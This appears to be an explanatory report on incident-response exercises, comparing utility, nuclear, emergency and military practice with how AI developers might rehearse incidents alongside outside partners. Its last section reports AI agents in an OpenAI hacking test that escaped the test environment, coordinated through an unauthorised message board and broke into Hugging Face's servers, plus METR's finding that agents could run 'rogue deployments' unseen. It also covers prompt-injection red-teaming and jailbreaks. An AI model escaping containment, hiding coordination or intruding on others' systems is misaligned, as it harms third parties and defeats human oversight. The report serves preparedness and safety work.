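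| **Who pays** | Mostly the plant owners, through fees to the NRC and FEMA | NERC, through charges that reach electricity customers; participants cover their staff time | The federal government; participants cover their staff time |
| **Who checks the fixes** | The NRC and FEMA, with a repeat demonstration | E-ISAC follows up, but each organisation decides what to do | Each organisation, for its own systems |

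The nuclear programme has the clearest way to confirm that a problem has been fixed, because the people who failed a task must repeat it in front of an evaluator. This works well for problems such as a late phone call or a confused public message. It would have helped little with the drones in GridEx, because a utility can't demonstrate a fix that requires a change in federal law.

E-ISAC has to rely on persuasion. After the 2023 exercise, it prepared an action plan and reconvened the tabletop executives the following March, when they agreed on the recommendations. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reported that several companies had already begun to act on some of them. A second meeting makes it harder for executives to forget what they said, but a company's statement that it has started work is much weaker evidence of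 improvement than a successful repeat of the task.

Voluntary exercises can also be more demanding. GridEx allows utilities to write their own injects, and a utility that expected a fine for every failure would probably choose an easy version of the scenario. NERC can penalise utilities that break its mandatory standards, so it keeps E-ISAC's staff apart from the staff who enforce them. Utilities can then tell E-ISAC about a weakness without reporting it to the enforcement staff. The NRC encourages honesty differently, by giving companies credit for finding their own mistakes, but that requires inspectors who have watched the exercise and know what a complete list of mistakes would include.

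NERC's cybersecurity standards require many electric utilities to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months, but they don't prescribe a particular exercise. A utility can comply by taking part in an exercise such as GridEx, running a tabletop exercise among its own staff, or responding to a real incident, so the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone from outside will take part.

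## Which teaches more, the scripted exercise or the lasting partnership?

A utility can test its response plan by holding a tabletop exercise in its own meeting room or by joining GridEx. No published study seems to have directly compared how much staff learn from scripted exercises and from lasting partnerships. Research on exercises in general suggests that a partnership is better for learning how another organisation works, while a scripted exercise is a cheaper way to practise one's own part often. Some of the best evidence that exercises help in a real emergency comes from Manchester, where the hospitals and ambulance crews that would have to work together rehearsed a scripted attack.

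### Four kinds of result

People can enjoy an exercise without learning anything, or learn something and never use it. Researchers often separate these outcomes using Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level model: how people react to the training, what they learn, whether they then behave differently, and how that affects the organisation's results. After a good exercise, a developer's staff might praise the event, remember which agency to call, rewrite the night shift's instructions and, one day, stop a runaway agent sooner.

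Most of the research stops at the first two levels. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) closely reviews 14 papers, selected from 140 that might concern tabletop exercises in computing. Only three of the 14 dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those offered a structured method, in which observers score measures such as the speed and accuracy of players' actions. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussions or surveys afterwards. The review therefore can't show whether tabletop exercises work, but it does show that the scripted form is common. Seven of the eight papers that described a format in enough detail used a prepared series of injects.

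Research on exercises for health emergencies has similar weaknesses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, mostly of tabletop exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and much of the advice consisted of the organisers' own reflections. Only two gave adequate information on every point of the reviewers' quality check. The review focused on design advice, so it left out studies that reported only whether an exercise had met its objectives. *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (Ghanawi) summarises a different review, of 29 articles, which described exercises as an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and also recommended more rigorous evaluation. Without that evaluation, it is hard to be sure that exercises improve planning.

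### What emergency crews say they learned

Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, in *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, pooled surveys from full-scale exercises in Norway and Sweden. The participants included police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and coast guards. From 564 articles, the reviewers kept seven that had used the same questionnaire, with 477 respondents in all. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 3.54 for learning and 3.64 for usefulness in real emergencies. Most respondents said they had learned something new about the other organisations.

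The highest scores came from a study by two of the reviewers, Berlin and Carlström. Its exercises required the 131 participants to take over parts of one another's work and try different ways of cooperating, and included time for seminars. Participants gave average scores of 3.78 for learning and 3.72 for usefulness. Carlström and colleagues attribute the better result partly to the seminars, which is plausible, but the scores are only 0.24 and 0.08 points above the averages for the whole group. These exercises also involved just three organisations each, while some of the others had more than 20, so their smaller size may have helped.

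Such ratings are a poor way to rank one kind of exercise against another. *Impact of Virtual Disaster Collaboration Exercises on Disaster Leadership at Hospitals* reports an average of 4.41 for learning among Saudi participants who answered similar questions after virtual exercises. Nordic rescue crews gave much lower ratings after exercises with real boats and vehicles, but the gap more likely reflects differences in prior knowledge or survey habits than better learning online.

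The earlier study *Why is collaboration minimised at the accident scene?* (Berlin and Carlström, 2011) may help explain the modest Nordic scores. It found that police, fire and ambulance services wanted to collaborate closely but avoided it in practice, because it created uncertainty and they had little incentive. An exercise in which each service does its usual job next to the others could satisfy all of them while teaching very little about cooperation.

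### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, ambulance services distributed simulated casualties and hospitals planned their care in real time. Both exercises tested a new plan for dividing large numbers of casualties among the region's hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

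*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks, and interviewed 21. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their personal training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the rest. This was the only statistically significant difference among 18 measures of how the response had gone. The two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten people in each said their role had been clear.

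The exercises may have raised confidence more than performance. Or people who had practised may have helped those who hadn't, which would hide the benefit in a comparison between the two groups. One interviewee said colleagues who had missed the exercises were glad to have someone there who knew what to do.

The interviews are more convincing than a high rating because they describe specific changes in procedure that other people could check. The health services were still refining the new casualty plan in May, and one interviewee said that they would not have used it that night without the confidence gained from Socrates. Another interviewee changed the order in which patients went to surgery, to leave room for head injuries. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply that they had found in the exercise.

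Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. They relied on volunteers' accounts of their own work and did not compare patient outcomes. Three of the researchers worked in the emergency department of Public Health England, the national health agency, when the exercises took place, but they weren't on the teams that delivered the exercises.

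Among the survey respondents, 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates said that it made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Eight people attended both. The gap suggests that practising a procedure teaches more than talking about it, but it is weak evidence on whether scripts or partnerships teach more, because both exercises had a prepared scenario and brought in organisations that would have to work together in a real attack.

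### Real partners who learned little

Organisations can exercise together and still learn little about cooperating. The Swedish Defence University's *Civil-military joint exercises are ineffective* (2024) describes research by Erik Hedlund and Aida Alvinius on seven exercises held in 2022 and 2023, with 661 participants. After observing the exercises and studying the documents, the researchers concluded that participants became only marginally better at cooperating. People avoided acknowledging difficulties and often did not know the relevant laws. According to the university's *Leadership and trust crucial for successful crisis exercises* (2025), civilians with little experience often felt insecure, which made it harder for them to learn and to coordinate with the military. A night administrator from a small hospital supplier might feel similarly insecure among AI engineers.

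An exercise in June 2024 went better. The Swedish Defence University's *Structured exercises strengthen civil-military cooperation in total defence* (2025) attributes this partly to a short list of objectives, which covered only evacuation and accommodation. The participants came from the same area and had worked together before, lawyers were available throughout, and everyone used the same decision-making method.

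This comes closest to comparing new and established partners, and it suggests that existing relationships help. But the organisers changed several things at once, and the researchers did not measure each one's effect. Hedlund planned further research from spring 2026. In the Swedish Defence University's *We need to create exercises that actually lead to learning* (2025), he said that civil-military cooperation still needed "a shared model".

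To separate the effects, researchers could give some of a developer's teams a scripted exercise with role players and others an exercise that the real partner helped design. Some months later, they could give all the teams the same unannounced task with the real partner and measure how long each one took.

### Time, cost and secrecy

Without such a trial, the choice depends largely on practical differences.

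| | Scripted exercise | Lasting partnership |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparation time** | Minutes for a small session from a ready-made script, three months or more for a large new tabletop | Often one to two years for a large exercise |
| **Cost to the smaller partner** | Nothing if a role player takes its place | Weeks of staff time, often from people who have no training duties |
| **Accuracy about the other organisation** | Only as good as the writers' knowledge | Better, provided the partner speaks openly |
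| **Ease of repetition** | High, since each new shift can play the same script | Low, since all the partners have to find time again |
| **Secrecy** | The developer can keep its weaknesses to itself | The partner sees the weaknesses, and its planners know the scenario in advance |
| **Survival of staff turnover** | The document survives, though its writers' reasons may be lost | Good if the agreement assigns duties to posts, poor if it relies on friendships |

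Scripted exercises usually take a lot of money or time to prepare unless someone else has already written the script. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) puts the usual price of a tabletop from an outside security firm at $30,000 to $50,000 and notes that CISA's templates suggest at least three months of planning. It proposes having a language model write and run much smaller exercises, called micro-tabletops. For example, an engineer who looks after a company's login system could face a new simulated attack every week without gathering a dozen colleagues.

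Standard materials don't guarantee that anyone will use them, either. *Enhancing disaster response of emergency medical teams through "TEAMS 3.0" training package* notes that only two organisations had officially delivered an earlier package for emergency medical teams in full.

### Is the real partner worth the trouble?

The best argument for partnership is that an organisation knows its own constraints better than a scriptwriter does. Chambers and colleagues found that when exercises lacked relevant participants, the players made inaccurate assumptions about roles and capabilities. In the invented hospital incident, a scriptwriter might assume that the night administrator can take the ordering system offline. The role player agrees to do so, and the developer's team contains the incident in 20 minutes. If the real administrator needs permission from a director who turns off his phone at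 night, the rehearsed response would fail.

Partners also get to know one another. Medical commanders in *Prehospital management provided by medical on-scene commanders in tunnel incidents in Oslo* said that bonds with the police and fire brigade, including those formed outside working hours, created trust that helped them work together. They also wanted more joint training, so they evidently did not think these bonds were enough.

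But familiarity can make people too polite. The Swedish participants who would not acknowledge difficulties were sitting with organisations they might need later, and the VIKING evaluators wanted harder disagreements between partners. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments. They advised putting people of similar rank in small groups before everyone shares what they have learned, because some participants are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues. This should help junior employees speak, but Chambers and colleagues point out that a group drawn from one role may be unable to answer questions that require another role's knowledge.

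Planning can also take up effort that should go into learning. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* includes a lesson from an Irish exercise with more than 200 participants that the public health response can lose priority if organisers test too many parts of an emergency plan at once. The Swedish exercise on evacuation and accommodation suggests a remedy, which is to agree on one or two shared problems and leave the rest for another year.

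The contacts that partners value can also become a weakness if cooperation never extends beyond the people who know one another, as Common Effort's organisers feared. Planners can check for this by running an exercise without the best-connected person on each side. If the others can't reach anyone on the other side, the partnership depends on those two people and will probably end when one of them changes jobs.

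### When is a script enough?

For a task inside one company, a scripted exercise may teach nearly as much as a partnership. The engineers who have to shut down an agent and save its command log can learn where the controls are without the supplier, but they do need to practise often. Several people in Manchester thought it helped that the exercises were fresh in their minds, and one doubted whether the training would have worked as well after six months. An annual meeting with a partner is unlikely to keep a night shift in practice, though nobody has established how fast the benefit fades.

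Scripts are also quick to revise. If an exercise shows that the log disappears when the agent stops, the company can correct the procedure and run the same scene again the next week. Dausey and colleagues recommended building exercises around problems found in earlier ones instead of starting with a scenario, which is easier when a small team controls the script.

A script can teach people something false about the other side, and repetition reinforces it. Staff who have phoned a role player ten times, and always reached a calm person with the right password, will expect the same of the real supplier. Ready-made scenarios carry a similar risk. Chambers and colleagues warn that they can reach more groups at the expense of realism and may need adapting, especially if the organisers want to assess performance. A language model playing the supplier could be even more misleading, because it can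 generate fluent answers to any question without any information about that company, and nobody from the supplier would be there to correct them.

### A script that the partner corrects

Most of these problems are easier to manage when a partner helps write a script that others can reuse. Exercise Socrates worked somewhat like this, using the Emergo Train System, a standard simulation format, to test the region's own casualty plan with its own hospitals. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such low-cost simulations and found that they can provide many of the learning benefits of full-scale exercises with less disruption. The review shares three authors with the Manchester study, so the two findings are not entirely independent.

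A public body can do some of the work that small partners can't afford. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency leads exercises across several sectors and supports other authorities' exercises with exercise management, technical help for role-play and evaluation, according to its *Exercises and training section*. A hospital supplier with such support would not need to employ its own exercise planners, though it would still have to explain how it operates.

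For the hospital incident, the supplier could spend a day correcting the developer's script and join one live exercise a year. In between, each of the developer's shifts could practice the corrected script with a role player. Before the live exercise, the developer's staff would write down what they expected at each stage, such as who at the supplier would answer the phone and how long the supplier would take to shut down the server. Wherever the supplier did something different, the planners would know which line of the script to change.

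## How do companies differ from armed forces and their civilian partners?

A developer has to show the hospital supplier its script before the supplier can correct it, including the places where the developer's own procedures are likely to fail. An army does something similar when it plans an exercise with an aid agency, but it has no customers to lose and much less reason to fear a lawsuit.

Armed forces spend much of peacetime on exercises, because a headquarters has few other ways to find out whether it works. A developer earns its money by building and selling models, and it answers to investors and customers who may never ask about exercises. This difference also affects staffing. In Common Effort, the civilians lacked the preparation time that the soldiers had. A developer can afford to hire exercise planners, but it can't easily replace the few engineers who know how to stop an agent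 and recover its logs, and they are also busy with the next model. The supplier can spare even fewer people.

An officer or a chief executive can order their own staff to attend an exercise, but not an outside party. A government, though, has authority over both its army and its diplomats and can tell them to work together. A developer, a cloud provider and a hospital supplier have no common superior, so only a contract or a law can oblige them to cooperate. The developer could write joint exercises into its agreements with large customers, but the supplier in the invented incident has never been its customer.

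Armed forces can share classified information with outsiders who hold the right clearance, while companies rely on confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, so a developer that shows its test methods to an outsider without such an agreement may lose that legal protection. The outsider may also be a competitor. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, rent out cloud computing and also belong to the industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

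AI models also change faster than military procedures. The organisers of VIKING 22 could spend more than two years preparing because the way a headquarters works with a UN mission changes slowly. An AI developer that took as long would probably be rehearsing the shutdown of a model it no longer ran. Even a 12-week test attack like those European banks undergo could outlast a model version. But the supplier's telephone number, its director's authority and the terms of a cloud contract don't change with every new model, and much of the trouble in the hospital incident comes from things like these.

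### What can a company lose by admitting a weakness?

Suppose an after-action report records that the developer's engineer needed four hours to find anyone at the supplier during an exercise. Eight months later, an agent alters real orders and a patient misses treatment. The patient's lawyer could ask a court to make the company hand over the report. If the company had not fixed the problem, the report would be evidence that it knew about the danger and did nothing. The report could also interest a regulator, particularly if the developer's published safety policy promised a faster response.

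Companies often try to limit this risk by having lawyers commission the work. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protection is well suited to an exercise. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, finding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees and four regulators. An after-action report is an even more ordinary business document, and it is of little use unless the people making the repairs can read it. Showing privileged advice to the supplier could also waive the privilege.

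Competition law creates a different problem when several developers attend. They can usually discuss how to detect a stolen password. But if they start discussing how long they would all keep a dangerous model off the market, they come close to an agreement between competitors to restrict supply, even if their reason is safety. A lawyer in the room can stop that discussion, but the exercise may need it.

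In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with legal arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Members may use what they learn to improve their incident response plans and red-team exercises. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete security improvements, but it does not describe them. The agreement so far covers only the six member companies, so it would not help a developer share information with a hospital supplier.

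Bad publicity about a failed exercise can hurt a company even if no court or regulator acts. A headline could worry customers who would never have read the report, and a competitor's sales staff could use it. Armed forces also suffer from bad publicity, as Joint Forces Command did after Millennium Challenge, but they don't risk losing customers to a competitor.

### What the 2015 Act protects

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is intended to remove some of these fears. It covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with one another or with the federal government. Cyber threat indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website or a new method of breaking in. Defensive measures are ways of detecting or blocking an attack.

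The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) summarises the protections for a company that removes personal information and follows the Act's other conditions. The company is not liable for the sharing, its exchanges with competitors do not breach antitrust law, and federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to the information. Giving indicators to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection, and the government may not use them for enforcement against the company. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State stressed this last protection in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026).

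In the hospital incident, the leaked password and the address from which the agent logged in would probably qualify as indicators, but the engineer's four-hour delay and the lawyers' argument about who should warn the hospitals would not. An after-action report consists mostly of findings like the delay and the argument, and in a tabletop exercise even the indicators are invented. The Act therefore protects information that companies share during a real attack much better than it protects the findings of an exercise.

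The Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what is needed. He would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

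In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring, because its latest extension ran only to 11 December. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it until the end of January. It lapsed again briefly before a law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helped companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on it at the time. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

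Congress could bypass him by extending the Act through a defence bill. The House of Representatives has passed one that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began moving a package that would fund the government and might include a defence bill, but negotiators had not released the text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Earlier funding bills have included short extensions of the Act, so another is also possible.

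Accounts from people in the industry differ on how much harm the lapses did. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 gap had little effect on the data organisations shared. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Daniel hadn't seen much change among those already sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. The three accounts are compatible, and Daniel's worry is the most relevant to shared exercises with AI developers, because many developers are still forming these relationships. Building a partnership that needs a year or two to plan its first large exercise is hard when Congress renews the law for only a few months at a time.

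### When the public partner loses its staff

CISA is the abbreviation for both the Act and the agency that ran the 2024 exercises with AI companies. The agency said those exercises helped both sides learn whom to contact, but many of those contacts later left.

Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of the agency's workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 of them took a buyout, and virtually all the senior officials left. More staff left later in 2025, and the agency reportedly sent some of those who remained to work on immigration enforcement. Its chief AI officer also left that year.

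Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported in 2026 that the agency had not replaced her. The agency also did not initially have access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. One anonymous industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, which the 2024 exercises were supposed to make clear.

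The government has since begun to rebuild the agency's workforce. On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). A figure given at a Senate hearing six days earlier put the agency still nearly 1,000 employees below its January 2025 size. But the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would remove about 867 positions and make cuts to the office that works with outside organisations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Axios instead reported a cut of up to 766 full-time jobs.

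The effect on exercises is unclear. The agency's October strategy keeps them but orders a review of its core services, without identifying which ones might shrink (The Vanguard USA, *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*, 2026). In August, House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to assess what the agency could no longer do (DiMolfetta, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, 2026). The agency is still working. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the November hearing that it had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent people to brief those at risk. Some experts doubted its effectiveness before the cuts, so not every weakness is new.

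One public partner is too few for a developer. The agency can replace the staff it loses, but new recruits won't know which of the developer's lawyers can release a log at night. The developer could also plan its exercises with a health agency, assign each duty to a post instead of a named person, and test the listed phone numbers every few months.

Other partnerships have the same weakness, as VIKING's organisers found when the Folke Bernadotte Academy left. Gold Eagle, Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, could give companies another public partner, but it would be exposed to the same political disputes. Industry groups warned in a July 2026 letter that Gold Eagle relied on the 2015 Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

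### Does any rule require a shared exercise?

Under the EU AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

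California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer whose agent scrambled the dialysis orders without hurting anyone might not have to report it. The state can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which gives the company another reason to worry about what an exercise might reveal.

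Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, but audits do not replace exercises. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The European code comes closest to requiring a shared test, because it expects signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Such an evaluation can reveal that a model is able to break into a server, but it doesn't require the company under attack, such as a hospital supplier, to practice its response. The main provisions of these laws and agreements don't require a developer to rehearse an incident with an outside party, whereas European authorities can compel a bank to undergo a mock attack.

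An exercise could still usefully test the reporting duties by checking whether the developer can establish within two days that its model was involved, and whether its report would be accurate. Planners would need to test the call to the supplier separately, because these reports go to authorities. A developer could meet every deadline and still leave the victim uninformed, and late notification was a problem in 2026.

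### Which military lessons carry over?

Companies can most easily adopt the practice of giving the outside party its own objectives, so that it has a reason to come back. Common Effort's neutral chair may be even more useful among companies. A research institute or a hospital association could lead the planning meetings, hold each company's confidential material and keep competitors from discussing subjects such as prices and release dates.

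AI developers and their partners can adopt only part of the military's long planning cycle. They can spend a year agreeing on who warns the hospitals and which logs each company will keep, because those decisions should outlast several models. They have to write the technical injects much later, perhaps in the last few weeks, once the developer knows which model and tools it will run. Developers should not copy the military's dependence on classification, which long kept outsiders from learning from Eligible Receiver.

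The contrast between the two settings is easy to exaggerate, because soldiers and aid workers don't fully share a goal. Doctors Without Borders, for example, keeps its distance from armed forces. Military institutions also protect their own interests, as Joint Forces Command did in Millennium Challenge. In both settings, the larger partner has most of the staff and information and can take over the planning without meaning to.

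Utilities and banks may be better models for AI developers than armies. Utilities and banks are mostly companies with their own lawyers, regulators and customers, yet they take part in demanding exercises. Banks do so even though they compete with one another, and utilities can tell E-ISAC about a weakness without reporting it to NERC's enforcement staff. AI developers have no equivalent of E-ISAC to connect them to the hospitals, suppliers and cloud providers their models might harm.

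For now, the partners could agree in advance on who receives which findings. The supplier would get everything it needs to protect its own server and contact the right people, while the developer would keep the details of its unreleased models private. A shorter public version could list each problem, the role responsible for fixing it and the date of the next test. A court could still order the developer to produce the full report, so its best protection in a patient's lawsuit would be a record that it had fixed the fault before the real incident.

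## What have AI developers and outside testers done together, and how did it hold up in 2026?

AI developers already let outsiders test their models, often before release. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, do much of this testing. Private testers include METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Gray Swan, a security company that runs public hacking competitions. These testers look for weaknesses in a model, but their tests don't rehearse how the developer and everyone else would respond if a test went wrong. Several tests did go wrong in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing.

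The arrangements that existed before those incidents came to light differed mainly in who designed the tests and how much the outsiders could see.

| | Who designs the tests | What the testers can use | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testing** | Researchers at the two institutes, with the developer's help | Models before and after release, plus some safeguards and internal documents | Yes, since 2024 |
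| **OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other** | Each company brings its own tests | Models already on sale, with some safeguards off | One round in 2025, with no announced schedule |
| **Gray Swan competition** | Gray Swan hosts it, and participants invent the attacks | 13 models working as agents in set scenarios | The partners expect to use the data in designing later ones |
| **METR's risk assessment** | METR | The most capable internal models and confidential information from four developers | The 2026 report was the first |

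### What the testers found

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. A year later, government researchers were also working with training data and with classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. The work with CAISI uncovered two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought them useless to an attacker because other safeguards stood in the way, and an engineer who trusts those safeguards has little reason to spend days trying to combine two faults that look harmless. Researchers then combined them with a known technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time.

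The UK institute worked with OpenAI between May and August 2025 on protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards. Government testers working with Anthropic found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. These accounts come from the companies themselves, but the findings probably mattered, because rebuilding a safeguard system is a lot of work to do just to please a partner.

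In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. A competitor has the skill to run such tests but also a motive to make the other company look bad. Because each company held results about the other, both had a reason to be fair.

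Gray Swan's competition drew on far more people, who tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and websites. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, and that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a developer can learn from attacks on a competitor's better-defended model. CAISI helped design the analysis and receives the data, including the participants' strategies, so the results can also improve government tests.

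Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and confidential information about how the companies used them for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026. METR concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

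Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to and free use of their models. It still needs their consent, so a company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next.

A report covering two months of work can also miss what happens in the third month. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch an incident response as it happened, but how much they could contribute would depend on their powers. For example, an evaluator who sees an agent attacking another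 company needs to know whether they may stop the test, phone the victim or only take notes.

None of these arrangements includes practice in responding to an incident. METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 comes closest, because a company has to notice a misbehaving agent before it can respond. Participants in CISA's two exercises in 2024 practised a response, but the resulting playbook doesn't cover harm that a model causes by itself.

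Outside testing nevertheless helped OpenAI's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and varied outside testers, although its grade was only a C+. The seven experts who set the grades used evidence up to 3 June. They had no way to know that agents in training at OpenAI had by then been leaving one another unauthorised messages for three weeks, which OpenAI later disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The grade was for how well OpenAI examined its models, which a company can do thoroughly even in a test environment that leaks.

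### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data. The agents came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, run with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They had exploited previously unknown flaws to get out of the test environment and had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

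Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without OpenAI's help. It reported the attack to the police, then on 16 July published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack by AI agents from an unknown source.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, but did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate what the agents had been doing. They found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were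 the same. It went public with its preliminary findings the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

So the companies were first in touch four days before they got the answer, which came from a request about something else. Each held part of the evidence, like the developer and the supplier in the invented hospital incident. A shared exercise could have started with Hugging Face asking whether the agents were OpenAI's, as it might have done on 16 July. To answer, OpenAI would have needed somebody who could compare Hugging Face's evidence with every test then running. The exercise would have shown within an afternoon whether anyone had that job.

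OpenAI had already failed to share information internally. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. They repaired the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

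OpenAI has since clarified who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test, and it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. It also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it understands what it means, and in May the team that saw the problem did not convey its significance.

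Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

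A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this, but an operations-based exercise, in which staff fed realistic attack records to their usual tools, would have revealed it quickly. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Other likely victims could apply before an incident, and a developer could check that their access works by holding an exercise with them.

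### One contractor, four developers

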